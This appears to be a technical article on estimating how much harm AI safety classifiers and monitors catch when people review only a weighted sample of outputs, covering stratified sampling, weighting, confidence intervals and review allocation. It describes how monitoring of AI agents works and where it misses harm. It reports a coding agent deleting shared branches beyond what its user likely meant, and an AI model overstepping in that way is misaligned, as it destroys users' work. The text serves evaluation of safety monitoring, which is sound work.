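# Comparing safety classifiers by gain curve when people review only a sample of the items

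## What a gain curve shows and why most items go unreviewed

A gain curve is a graph of how much of the harm in a collection of AI outputs or actions people find as they review the items in order, starting with those a classifier ranks as most likely to be harmful. Marketers draw such curves for mailing lists, and chemists draw them for drug candidates. In AI safety, a team that can pay to review only one output in a hundred can use the curve to see what share of the harmful outputs it would find. Drawing the curve exactly requires a human verdict on every item. Few teams can pay for that, so they estimate the curve from a sample.

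A safety classifier is usually a machine-learning model. It gives a piece of text or a proposed action a numerical score, which is meant to be higher the more likely the item is to be harmful. A harmful item might be a chatbot's reply that walks a user through growing a dangerous pathogen. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI screens GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse in two steps. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response.

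Unsafe actions come from agents, AI systems that run commands and use tools on a person's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are outdated lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic built its classifier to block such commands before they run.

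Most classifiers act through a threshold. Items that score above it go to a person or a model that costs more to run, or the system blocks them. Whoever pays for the next step needs to know the share of traffic above the threshold, because the threshold's value alone doesn't show the workload. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of the kind that guards Anthropic's Claude models. Its final score for a suspicious exchange is 0.55 times the raw output of one model plus 0.45 times that of another, and a reader can't tell from a threshold of, say, 2 how many exchanges will exceed it. In that system, the first stage, which costs less to run, passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. The figure is about 8% in a Google DeepMind system that *Exstill* covers.

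Human reviewers get only a small fraction of the items that a monitor checks. According to Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents had gone through tens of millions of sessions by March 2026 and raised about 1,000 alerts that called for human review, fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

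So it makes sense for a team to fix the depth, which is the fraction r of all items that it flags, starting with the highest scores. Comparing two classifiers at the same depth is also fairer than comparing them at the same threshold. A threshold of 0.8 may flag 1% of items under one classifier and 6% under another, and the second would then find more harm simply because it flags six times as many items.

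### The curve and its relatives

Call the fixed set of scored items the pool, and let it hold N items. Item i has a score s_i and a verdict y_i, which is 1 if reviewers would call the item harmful and 0 if they would not. Let t_r be the score that a fraction r of the pool exceeds. The gain at depth r is the share of all harmful items that lie above t_r:

$$G(r)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i>t_r\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i}$$

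The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in the braces holds and zero otherwise, so the numerator is the number of harmful items the team flags and the denominator is the total number of harmful items. This fraction is called recall, and the gain curve plots it against depth.

If 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and the 50 highest-scored outputs include 12 of them, then G(0.05) = 12/20 = 0.6. Random scores would on average give the straight line G(r) = r, so G(0.05) would be 0.05. The documentation for yardstick's *lift_curve*, a function in the statistics language R, illustrates this baseline with an advertising example in which a firm that contacts a random 10% of its customers can expect 10% of the responses.

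At the other extreme, a perfect classifier would rank every harmful item above every harmless one. If π is the share of harmful items in the pool, the best possible curve is r/π until it reaches 1, then flat. Here π is 0.02, so the best curve reaches 1 at depth 0.02. At depth 0.01 it is only 0.5, because ten flagged outputs can contain at most ten of the twenty harmful ones.

*Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* (Ash and Hughes-Oliver, 2022) applies the same curve to drug discovery. The items are chemical compounds instead of outputs, and those that act on a target protein correspond to the harmful outputs. The paper's example data contain 85 active compounds among about 3,200, so the ideal curve reaches its maximum after 85 tests.

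Ash and Hughes-Oliver also give a rule for ties, which matter whenever scores are coarse. A language model that rates its confidence from 1 to 5 will give thousands of items the same score, so there may be no cut-off that flags exactly the fraction r. They set t_r to the lowest score that has at least a fraction 1 − r of the items at or below it, and count only items strictly above t_r. This excludes the whole tied group at the boundary, so a lucky ordering within that group can't make a classifier look better.

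Three other measures are closely related to the gain curve. The lift curve plots G(r)/r, the gain as a multiple of what random flagging would find, which is 12 in the small example. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 12/50 or 0.24, and it equals πG(r)/r. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve has the same vertical axis as the gain curve, but its horizontal axis is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 38 of 980, or 3.9%.

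The choice among these graphs matters when harm is rare. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) puts harassment at 0.88% of production traffic. At that rate, a classifier that flags nothing is right more than 99% of the time. A false positive rate of 5% looks excellent on an ROC plot because it is close to the left edge, yet in 100,000 conversations it means nearly 5,000 false alarms against 880 conversations that contain harassment. On a gain curve, those false alarms count toward the depth, so the axis shows the extra reviewing they require. Ash and Hughes-Oliver favour the gain curve and its rescaled versions for much the same reason, since these remain easy to interpret when one class is tiny and only a small part of the list can be tested. In their field, people commonly look only at depths below 0.1, and some screens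 go below 0.001.

### Reviewing a sample

The denominator of G(r) is hard to measure because it includes harmful items that the classifier ranked near the bottom, and nobody can count those without reviewing low-ranked items. Verdicts on flagged items alone give precision, but not gain. For example, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI's monitor sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers. Such reviews can establish how many alerts were right, but not how many bad sessions raised no alert.

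Most teams can't review every item, because at two minutes each, 100,000 items would take more than 3,300 hours. A random sample is feasible to review but contains very few harmful items. At the rate above, 1,200 randomly drawn conversations would include about 11 with harassment. Labelled examples of unsafe agent actions are even scarcer. Anthropic tested its action classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls but only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, because each such case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a live session and someone to capture and label it.

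The solution is to sample more heavily where harm is likely, then correct for the uneven sampling. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* does this with 200 positives and 1,000 negatives per category of harm. It oversamples conversations that an automated pipeline had flagged, then reweights the results to match production rates.

Survey statisticians met this problem in the 1930s. At a conference in Washington in April 1937, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman about a study of household spending. Finding out a family's income was cheap, but a full account of its spending took a long and expensive interview. Neyman's solution, published in 1938, was to sample twice. The survey would first record the income of many families and sort them into income groups, then interview a few families drawn at random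 from each group. Neyman called this double sampling, now usually called two-phase sampling.

Double sampling does not always reduce variance. In one of Neyman's worked examples, where the cheap measurement cost a quarter as much as an interview, double sampling gave a variance nearly 6% higher than spending all the money on interviews. When the cheap measurement cost a fortieth as much, spending all the money on interviews gave a variance more than 46% higher than double sampling. A team with a safety classifier is in an even better position, because it already has a score for every item.

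Saegusa (2014), in *Bootstrapping Two-phase Sampling*, sets out the modern form of two-phase sampling. In phase one, researchers record easily collected information on all N items and use it to divide them into strata, groups sampled at different rates. For a safety classifier, a stratum is usually a band of scores. In phase two, they draw n_j of the N_j items in stratum j at random, without replacement, and take the more laborious measurement, here a human verdict, only on those items. Every item in the stratum has the same known chance of being reviewed, n_j/N_j, called its inclusion probability. The sampling weight is one divided by that probability, and it is the number of pool items that each reviewed item represents. If reviewers see one item in 30, each reviewed item counts for 30.

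The selection within each stratum has to be random. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, describe how two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, used judgment to choose a representative part of the 1921 census to keep. They selected 29 of Italy's 214 large districts so that the averages matched the country's on several characteristics, but the selection was far off on others. Neyman used the case in 1934 to argue for random selection within strata. A reviewer who hand-picks "typical" outputs runs the same risk, and without inclusion probabilities can't compute weights to correct the error.

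### Intervals, coverage and the bootstrap

Reviewing a different random sample of items would give a different estimate of the gain curve. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample, that accounts for this variation. Its coverage is how often, over repeated sampling, the interval contains the true value. If we drew 100 samples and computed a 95% interval for G(0.01) from each, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true value.

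Neyman introduced both ideas in the 1934 paper, and they puzzled the audience. *The Second Controversy*, published by Statistics Canada, quotes the British statistician Arthur Bowley, who asked whether such an interval gives the chance that the true proportion lies within its limits. Bowley thought it did not, and that one knew only that the proportion was inside or that "an improbable event had occurred". Neyman replied that the question belonged to Bayes' form of the problem, which starts from probabilities for the unknown value itself. Bowley was right about the interval, because the 95% is a property of the procedure, and any single interval either contains the true gain or misses it.

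Coverage is hard to check in ordinary use because one sample can't show whether a procedure with a stated coverage of 95% actually has only 80%. To check it directly, researchers need a pool in which every item has a verdict, so that they can draw repeated samples and count the misses.

Many intervals for gain curves come from the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979 and which uses repeated computation instead of a formula. A computer draws n items at random with replacement from the n reviewed items, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the estimate from this resample and repeats the process, say, 2,000 times. In the simplest version, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Saegusa describes the same operation as giving the items random weights, where an item's weight is the number of times it is drawn and every item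 has a 1/n chance at each draw. Equal chances suit a simple random sample, but if reviewers saw 40% of one stratum and a third of a percent of another, the resampling has to imitate that design.

### The pool and the traffic behind it

"The true gain" can mean two things. The pool target is the curve a team would draw if reviewers went through all N items in this pool. The traffic target is the curve for the wider stream the pool came from. A team wants the pool target when it asks how much of last week's harm classifier A ranked in the top 1%, and the traffic target when it is choosing a classifier for next month.

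Intervals are wider for the traffic target than for the pool target because the traffic target has a second source of error. For the pool target, error comes only from the choice of items to review, and it disappears once reviewers have seen every item. The traffic target also has error from which items happened to arrive, since another week would have brought different ones. Saegusa's large-sample theory has a separate random term for each source. The second-phase term, for the choice of items to review, shrinks as the reviewed share of each stratum grows and disappears at 100%, while the first-phase term remains. Ash and Hughes-Oliver have the activity of every compound in their data but still put intervals around the curve, because they treat the compounds as a random sample from a larger population.

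Neither kind of interval accounts for changes in the stream after the pool was collected, such as users finding a new way to extract harmful answers.

### A pool of 100,000 outputs

Suppose a team has scored a pool of 100,000 outputs with two classifiers, A and B, and can pay for 1,000 human verdicts. The team sorts the pool by A's score and divides it into three strata: the 1,000 highest-scored outputs (high), the next 9,000 (middle) and the remaining 90,000 (low). Flagging only the high stratum gives a depth of 0.01, and flagging the high and middle strata gives a depth of 0.10. Reviewers get a random sample of 400 outputs from the high stratum and 300 from each of the other two.

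| Stratum | Outputs in the pool | Reviewed | Inclusion probability | Sampling weight | Found harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 300 | 1/30 | 30 | 15 |
| Low | 90,000 | 300 | 1/300 | 300 | 1 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | | | 216 |

Of the 216 harmful outputs that reviewers found, 200 come from the high stratum. That proportion is not G(0.01), because reviewers saw two in five of the high-scored outputs but only one in 300 of the low-scored ones, so the single harmful output found in the low stratum has a weight of 300.

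## Sampling theory on estimating one curve

To draw A's gain curve from these verdicts, the team counts each reviewed output as many times as its sampling weight. Let S be the set of reviewed items and w_i the weight of item i. The estimated gain at depth r is the weighted count of harmful items above the cut-off t_r, divided by the weighted count of all harmful items:

$$\hat G(r)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,y_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i>t_r\}}{\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,y_i}$$

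The weight w_i = 1/p_i cancels the inclusion probability p_i. Over repeated sampling, reviewers see item i in a fraction p_i of the samples, and each time it adds y_i/p_i to the denominator. Its average contribution is p_i × y_i/p_i = y_i, the same as if reviewers saw every item. The denominator therefore averages the true number of harmful items in the pool, and the numerator averages the true number of harmful items above the cut-off. Survey statisticians call this kind of weighted sum a Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952.

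Every output has a score before anyone reviews it, so the team knows exactly which outputs make up the top 1%, and the horizontal axis of the curve has no sampling error. For the same reason, the team can use one set of verdicts for both classifiers. To draw B's curve, it keeps the verdicts and weights but uses B's scores and cut-offs. The weights still come from A's strata, because those strata determined each output's chance of review.

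In the example, the 200 harmful outputs from the high stratum represent 200 × 2.5 = 500 in the pool, the 15 from the middle stratum represent 15 × 30 = 450, and the one from the low stratum represents 300. The estimated total is 1,250, so G(0.01) is 500/1,250 = 0.40 and G(0.10) is 950/1,250 = 0.76. Without weights, the same verdicts would give 200/216 = 0.93 and 215/216 = 0.995, and the team would believe that A misses almost no harmful outputs.

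The estimated curve rises in steps, one for each harmful output that reviewers found. It rises by 0.002 at each of the 200 found in the high stratum and by 0.024 at each of the 15 found in the middle stratum. It then stays at 0.76 until the one harmful output found in the low stratum, where it jumps by 0.24 to 1. If B ranks that output in its top 1%, B's curve also jumps by 0.24, but near its left edge.

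A single verdict can therefore change the estimates a great deal. If reviewers had found no harmful outputs among the 300 from the low stratum, the estimated total would be 950 and G(0.10) would be 1.00; if they had found two, these would be 1,550 and 0.61.

### Bias and consistency

Both weighted counts are right on average, but their ratio is slightly off. Suppose the pool contains 500, 450 and 300 harmful outputs in its three strata, which makes the true G(0.10) 0.76. A random sample of 300 outputs from the low stratum will include no harmful output about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time and two about 18% of the time. With the other two counts held at their true values, a sample with none raises the estimate by 0.24, while a sample with two lowers it by only 0.15. As a result, the estimate averages about 0.80.

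*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses inverse-probability weights to shrink a test set that contains a few illicit cases among many benign ones. Its weighted counts of hits and errors are unbiased, but a ratio of such counts, such as precision, can be biased in a finite sample. Recall avoids this bias because the labels already exist and the smaller test set keeps every illicit case. A team with an unlabelled pool can't ensure that its sample keeps every illicit case, because it doesn't yet know which items are illicit.

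The bias matters less relative to the random error as the number of reviews grows, because the bias is roughly inversely proportional to that number and the random error is inversely proportional to its square root. With 3,000 reviews in the low stratum instead of 300, the bias in the example would fall from about 0.04 to about 0.004, and the standard error from about 0.18 to about 0.06.

Saegusa and Wellner (2013), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation Under Two-Phase Sampling*, prove a theorem that implies the weighted curve is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true curve as the sample grows. The theorem shows that, under stratified sampling without replacement, weighted averages converge to their true values over a family of quantities at once. Counts of harmful items above every possible cut-off form such a family, so the entire estimated curve converges as long as the pool contains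 some harm. The theorem requires that every item's inclusion probability stay above some positive floor and that the reviewed share of each stratum approach a positive value as the pool grows. A stratum where reviewers see one output in 300 and find a single harmful one formally satisfies these conditions, but it is far from the large samples that the theorem describes.

### The standard error

The usual way to get a standard error for a ratio is to replace it with a straight-line approximation, which statisticians call linearisation or the delta method. Write A_r for the number of harmful items above the cut-off and Y for the number in the pool, with hats for their weighted estimates. The error of the estimated gain is

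$$\hat G-G=\frac{\hat A_r-G\,\hat Y}{\hat Y}\approx\frac{\hat A_r-G\,\hat Y}{Y}=\sum_{i\in S}w_i u_i,\qquad u_i=\frac{y_i\,(I_i-G)}{Y}$$

where I_i is 1 for items in the top fraction r and 0 for the rest. The only approximation is the replacement of Ŷ by Y in the denominator. The result is an ordinary weighted total of the quantity u, whose sum over the whole pool is zero. A harmless item has u = 0. A harmful item above the cut-off has a positive u, since finding it pushes the estimate up, and a harmful item below the cut-off has a negative one.

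Sampling theory has a standard formula for the variance of a weighted total under stratified sampling:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat G)=\sum_j N_j^2\left(1-\frac{n_j}{N_j}\right)\frac{v_j}{n_j}$$

Here v_j is the sample variance of u among the reviewed items of stratum j, computed with the estimated G and Y. The factor in brackets is the finite-population correction. It brings a stratum's contribution to zero once reviewers have seen all of it. For G(0.10) the formula gives these contributions:

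| Stratum | Estimated harmful outputs | Standard error of that count | u of a harmful output | Share of the variance of G(0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 19 | 0.00019 | 0.04% |
| Middle | 450 | 112 | 0.00019 | 1.4% |
| Low | 300 | 299 | −0.00061 | 98.6% |

The total variance is 0.0336, so the standard error is about 0.18. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the low stratum, where reviewers found one harmful output. The high stratum contributes almost none, though it received 400 verdicts, 40% of the total. At depth 0.01 the standard error is about 0.10, and the low stratum still contributes 87% of the variance. A separate theory covers how to divide the reviews among the strata.

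The standard error of 0.18 applies to the pool target. For the traffic target, the team adds the variance that would remain even if reviewers saw all 100,000 outputs, which is G(1 − G)/Y, or 0.00015. This raises the standard error only from 0.183 to 0.184. When reviewers see so little of the low stratum, the choice of target hardly affects the width of the interval.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.40 to 1.12, but gain cannot exceed 1. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, avoid impossible limits by working on the logit scale, where a proportion G becomes ln(G/(1 − G)). They study algorithms that search hospital records for patients with a given condition. Doctors read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the other charts. Their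 formula for the variance of recall is the one above without the flagged group's contribution, which full review reduces to zero. Dividing the standard error by G(1 − G) converts it to the logit scale, giving about 1.0 in the example. Converted back, the interval for G(0.10) runs from 0.31 to 0.96.

Linearisation fails when reviewers find no harm below the cut-off. The estimate is then 1, u is zero for every reviewed item, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. If the low stratum contains 300 harmful outputs, this will happen in 37% of samples, and a team with such a sample would report that A finds all the harm, with no uncertainty, when it actually finds 76%.

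Tang and colleagues handle this case with an exact bound, which is the largest number of harmful items a group could contain while leaving at least a 2.5% chance that a random sample from it includes none. For a sample of 300 from 90,000 items, the bound is about 1,100. If the team takes the 950 harmful outputs above the cut-off as given, its interval for G(0.10) runs from 950/2,050, or 0.46, to 1. The interval is still wide, but it accurately reflects what 300 harmless verdicts can establish.

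The variance formula depends on how items are selected. A system that reviews live traffic can't wait to draw a fixed number from a finished pool, so it may select each item by an independent coin toss as it arrives. Saegusa and Wellner find that drawing a fixed number without replacement gives smaller large-sample variances than coin tosses do, so applying the coin-toss formula to a fixed-size sample will often make intervals wider than necessary. In the example, using coin tosses instead of a fixed number would roughly double the variance of the harmful count in the high stratum but barely change it in the low stratum, where harm is very rare.

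### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem with screening tests. A patient with a suspicious scan usually gets a biopsy and a patient with a clear scan usually doesn't, so anyone who computes the test's accuracy from biopsied patients alone undercounts the cancers it missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes called this error "verification bias" in a 1983 paper. In *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, Alonzo and Pepe (2005) note that verifying suspicious cases at a higher rate may be more ethical as well as cheaper.

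Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, works through a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The test flags 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy. Doctors verify all 170 people with a positive result but only 83 of the 830 with a negative one, and they find the disease in two of those 83. Among verified people, the test's recall (sensitivity, in medical language) is 80/82, or 98%, but its true recall is 80%. Begg and Greenes's correction, which is the weighted estimator with two strata, scales each group up to its full size. The two missed cases become 2 × 830/83 = 20, and recall becomes 80/(80 + 20) = 80%.

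Precision needs no correction in Alonzo's example. It is 80/170, or 47%, with or without the unverified people, because it depends only on people with a positive result, and doctors verified all of them. A safety team sometimes does need to correct precision. In the pool of 100,000 outputs, the top 10% spans two strata with different sampling rates. Reviewers found 215 harmful outputs among the 700 they saw there, an unweighted precision of 31%, but the weighted estimate is 950/10,000, or 9.5%.

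The bias can be large in real studies. Alonzo describes a study of heart scans in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Only 78 had the definitive test for coronary artery disease. They included 62.5% of the patients with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Correcting for the bias lowered the estimated recall from 74% to 24%.

That correction is valid only if, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to verify was unrelated to whether they were ill. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It may not hold in practice, because a doctor who orders an invasive test for a patient with a clear scan probably has some other reason to suspect illness. The assumption does hold when a computer draws the sample at random with probabilities that depend only on the score.

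For tests with a continuous score, Alonzo and Pepe proposed several estimators of recall at each cut-off, which Alonzo presents together. One uses weighting. Full imputation replaces every verdict, known or not, with a model's predicted probability of disease. Mean-score imputation keeps the known verdicts and uses predictions only for the rest. The doubly robust estimator combines predictions with weights and is consistent if either the prediction model or the inclusion probabilities are correct.

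These estimators behave very differently when the model is poor. Suppose the model is accurate for the top 10% of the pool but predicts only 90 harmful outputs in the low stratum, one per thousand, when the true number is 300. Full imputation puts G(0.10) at 950/1,040, or 0.91. Mean-score imputation does no better, because it replaces predictions with reviewers' labels for only 300 of the 90,000 outputs. The doubly robust estimator also starts from 90 but adds a correction based on the reviewed outputs. The model predicted 0.3 harmful outputs among the 300 reviewed and reviewers found one, so the estimator adds 300 × (1 − 0.3) = 210, giving a total of 300 and a gain of 0.76. This estimate depends as heavily on the single harmful output as plain weighting does.

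Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, criticise all of these corrections for this reason. In their example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan, and biopsies of 75 of these find 50 cancers. Doctors also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. If these biopsies find five cancers, the corrected recall is 57%. It is 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers argue that a robust method's estimate should not change so much when one patient in a 500-patient study changes status.

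The instability comes mainly from the data. Each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients, so any method that is right on average without relying on a model's assumptions has to change its estimate when one of them turns out to have cancer. The mistake is to report the estimate without an interval that reflects this instability. Cronin and Vickers found this mistake in a study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected recall of 100% with no confidence interval. The figure was 100% because none of the women with a negative test and a follow-up examination had the disease. If one of them had had it, the figure would have dropped to 70%.

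Another of Cronin and Vickers's examples suggests that the correction is more trustworthy when more missed cases have been found. In a study of heart imaging in 14,273 patients, doctors had found 32 people whom the test missed, and the corrected recall was 65%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that 25 missed cases would have given 68% and 40 would have given 62%. Only 13% of these patients had the definitive examination, compared with 28% of the women in the cervical cancer study, but with 32 missed cases the estimate was far more stable. A safety team can likewise check how many harmful items its reviewers found below the cut-off before looking at the sample size.

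### Predicted harm for every item

The doubly robust estimator has a simpler form that shows where its extra precision comes from. Let m_i be a model's predicted probability that item i is harmful. The predictions can come from a language model that reads each output, from a second classifier, or from A's own score converted to a probability. The estimated number of harmful items above the cut-off is the sum of the predictions there, plus a weighted sum of the errors that reviewers found:

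$$\hat A_r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i I_i+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,(y_i-m_i)\,I_i$$

Dropping I_i from both sums gives the estimated total Ŷ, and the gain is Â_r/Ŷ. Survey statisticians call this a model-assisted estimator. The model supplies a first guess for all N items, and the reviewed sample corrects it. A bad model therefore makes the two counts less precise but doesn't bias them, provided the team fixed the predictions without using the sampled verdicts.

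Machine-learning researchers developed the same idea in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average under simple random sampling, their formula is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. A later version, which multiplies the predictions by a factor tuned to reduce the variance, matches the regression estimator from survey statistics. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the same links, as well as one to double sampling, and notes that survey work has focused on averages and totals.

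A point on a gain curve is a ratio of totals, and Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to it. One of their motivating examples is a social media company that has the text of billions of comments but can pay people to label only a few. Their estimator for recall starts from the weighted estimate and adds a correction:

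$$\hat G_{\mathrm{PP}}=\hat G+\omega\,\big(G^{m}_{\mathrm{pool}}-\hat G^{m}_{\mathrm{sample}}\big)$$

Both terms in the brackets are gains computed with predictions in place of verdicts, one over the whole pool and the other over the weighted sample. Their difference shows how far the sample is from typical, and ω determines how much to adjust for it. Zou and colleagues prove that with the best ω the large-sample variance is never higher than that of weighting alone. This guarantee does not apply when ω is fixed at 1. Their proof also assumes that each item enters the sample independently with a known probability, so the result is only a guide for stratified draws of fixed size.

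The gain in precision depends on how much of the variation in the verdicts the predictions explain. In the linearised variance, the error y_i − m_i replaces y_i, so u becomes (y_i − m_i)(I_i − G)/Y. In a stratified sample, if the model gives every output in a stratum the same prediction, the two sums involving m cancel exactly at a cut-off on the stratum's edge. The estimate then doesn't change, because the stratification already accounts for that information. Predictions help only if they separate harmful from harmless outputs within a stratum, especially within the low one.

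That is difficult when harm is rare. Suppose the low-scored stratum has 90,000 outputs, 300 of them harmful, and a second model picks out 900 that include 225 of the harmful ones. Even if the model predicted the correct harm rate for the 900 and for the rest, it would cut the stratum's variance by only about 19%, because most of the 900 are harmless and its predictions don't distinguish them from the harmful ones. If it found the same 225 in a group of 250, the cut would be 67%. Replays on collections that people have labelled in full measure what such models achieve in practice.

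Zou and colleagues found in simulations that even predictions made of random noise reduced the variance of estimated recall. By chance, 12% of a simple random sample might score above a cut-off that only 10% of the pool exceeds, and comparing the two shares corrects some of the resulting error. Zou and colleagues also show that the score under evaluation can itself serve as the prediction. A stratified sample with a boundary at the cut-off already has the right share on each side, so a model's predictions have little of this imbalance left to correct.

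Tuning can also make the estimate worse, because the team must estimate ω from the same few verdicts. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyzes this problem for averages of normally distributed data. In that setting, the tuned estimator beats the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds a certain level, and it always does worse if the correlation is zero. Verdicts on rare harm are far from normally distributed, which makes tuning harder. A team that found only one harmful output in its low stratum has almost no information for choosing ω, and would do better to fix it in advance from earlier data.

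The formula for Â_r corrects the count above the cut-off using only errors from above it. A single correction for the whole pool can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a language model predicts 700, 450 and 100 harmful outputs in the three strata, where the truth is 500, 450 and 300. Its total of 1,250 is right, so a pooled correction would change nothing, and G(0.10) would come out at 1,150/1,250 = 0.92 instead of 0.76. Mozer describes the same problem in randomised trials, where a correction pooled over the treatment and control groups leaves a bias that no amount of extra labelling removes. Mozer also warns that companies update language models without notice. If one version scores the reviewed outputs and a later version scores the rest, the errors in the sample no longer represent those in the pool.

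Predictions can also be used to adjust the weights. Calibration, a method from survey sampling, changes each weight slightly so that the weighted sample matches a known figure for the pool, such as the average prediction. Saegusa and Wellner note that plain weighting can be severely inefficient because it ignores what phase one recorded about unreviewed items. Of the calibration methods they compare, only their own, which first subtracts the pool average from the predictions, is guaranteed to improve on plain weighting under both coin-toss sampling and draws without replacement.

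### Items with no chance of review

Weighting can't correct for a design that never samples some items, because an inclusion probability of zero has no inverse. Suppose reviewers look only at A's top 10% and estimate that it contains 950 harmful outputs. The gain is 950/(950 + X), where X is the number of harmful outputs among the 90,000 that nobody reviews. If X is 0, the gain is 1.00, and if X is 9,000, the gain is less than 0.10. Reviewers would give the same verdicts in both cases, so no analysis of the verdicts can tell the two apart. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified, and reviewing more of the flagged outputs doesn't help. Without further assumptions, the team can conclude only that G(0.10) lies between 0.01 and 1.

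The team could narrow the range by assuming that harm is no more common below the cut-off than in the middle stratum just above it, where the rate is 5%. Then X is at most 4,500 and the gain is at least 0.17. But this depends on the classifier ranking harm sensibly at low scores, which it would not do for a new kind of attack that it fails to recognise.

Besides precision, the team can estimate the shape of the curve up to depth 0.10, because the unknown total cancels from the ratio of two gains. In the example, G(0.01)/G(0.10) is 500/950, or 0.53, for any X. The total also cancels when the team compares two classifiers at the same depth. Suppose reviewers sample from the outputs that A or B flags at depth 0.01, and the weighted counts are 500 harmful outputs for A and 400 for B. The team can then estimate that A's gain is 1.25 times B's, but it can't tell whether the two gains are 0.50 and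 0.40 or 0.05 and 0.04.

Some teams try to reconstruct weights after the review by modelling how the reviewed items differ from the rest. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested this on 1,620 fully labelled sound clips from 15 kinds of places. They hid most of the labels, used five rules to choose which clips to reveal, and compared a classifier's reweighted accuracy with its true accuracy. Weights from a logistic regression worked well with up to 300 labels when the rule picked clips as unlike one another as possible. The weights overcorrected when the rule picked the most typical clip from each cluster, and corrected nothing when it picked the clips the classifier was least sure of. In that last case, a small sample could not include any confident predictions, so it gave no evidence of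 how often those predictions were right.

Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues also criticize simple random sampling, whose accuracy estimates were right on average but varied widely from one sample to the next. For a safety team, this variation is a better problem to have than the bias of a hand-picked or purely score-driven sample, because the team can compute the variation from the design but can't see the bias. Tang and colleagues' method requires each item to have a known, positive inclusion probability and assumes that reviewers' verdicts are correct. The probability can be very small. In the example, 300 random reviews below the cut-off raise the lowest plausible value of G(0.10) from 0.01 to 0.46, even if all 300 outputs turn out to be harmless.

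## Sampling theory on which items to review

In the example, the team used 400 of its 1,000 reviews on the high stratum, which contributed 0.04% of the variance of G(0.10). Dividing the 1,000 reviews differently among the strata would have given a much smaller standard error. The rule for finding such a split comes from Neyman's 1934 paper, which argued for random selection within strata.

### Dividing the reviews among strata

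Let σ_j be the standard deviation of the linearised variable u within stratum j. Before the finite-population correction, the stratum contributes N_j²σ_j²/n_j to the variance of the estimated gain, so one more review there lowers the variance by about N_j²σ_j²/n_j². Under the team's split, one more review in the low stratum would lower it about 1,900 times as much as one more in the high stratum. The team should therefore move reviews from high to low until the next review is worth the same everywhere. That happens when n_j is proportional to N_jσ_j:

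$$n_j=n\,\frac{N_j\sigma_j}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The finite-population correction doesn't change it, because the correction subtracts the same amount from the variance however the team divides the reviews.

In its original form, the rule gives the best split for estimating a total or an average, which here would be the prevalence of harm. Chen and Lumley (2021), in *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models*, describe how to extend it to other estimates by replacing the measured quantity with its influence function, which gives the amount by which each item moves the estimate. For a gain, that is u. If a stratum lies entirely on one side of the cut-off, σ_j is proportional to the standard deviation of the verdicts, multiplied by 1 − G above the cut-off and by G below it. For G(0.10) = 0.76, the calculation is:

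| Stratum | Outputs × standard deviation of verdicts | Multiplier | Product | Best number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 × 0.500 = 500 | 0.24 | 120 | 26 |
| Middle | 9,000 × 0.218 = 1,962 | 0.24 | 471 | 104 |
| Low | 90,000 × 0.0576 = 5,187 | 0.76 | 3,943 | 870 |

This split lowers the standard error of G(0.10) from 0.18 to 0.11. With the original proportions, the team would need more than 2,500 reviews to do as well. The new split also lowers the chance that reviewers find no harm in the low stratum from 37% to 5%. The variance formula fails when they find none.

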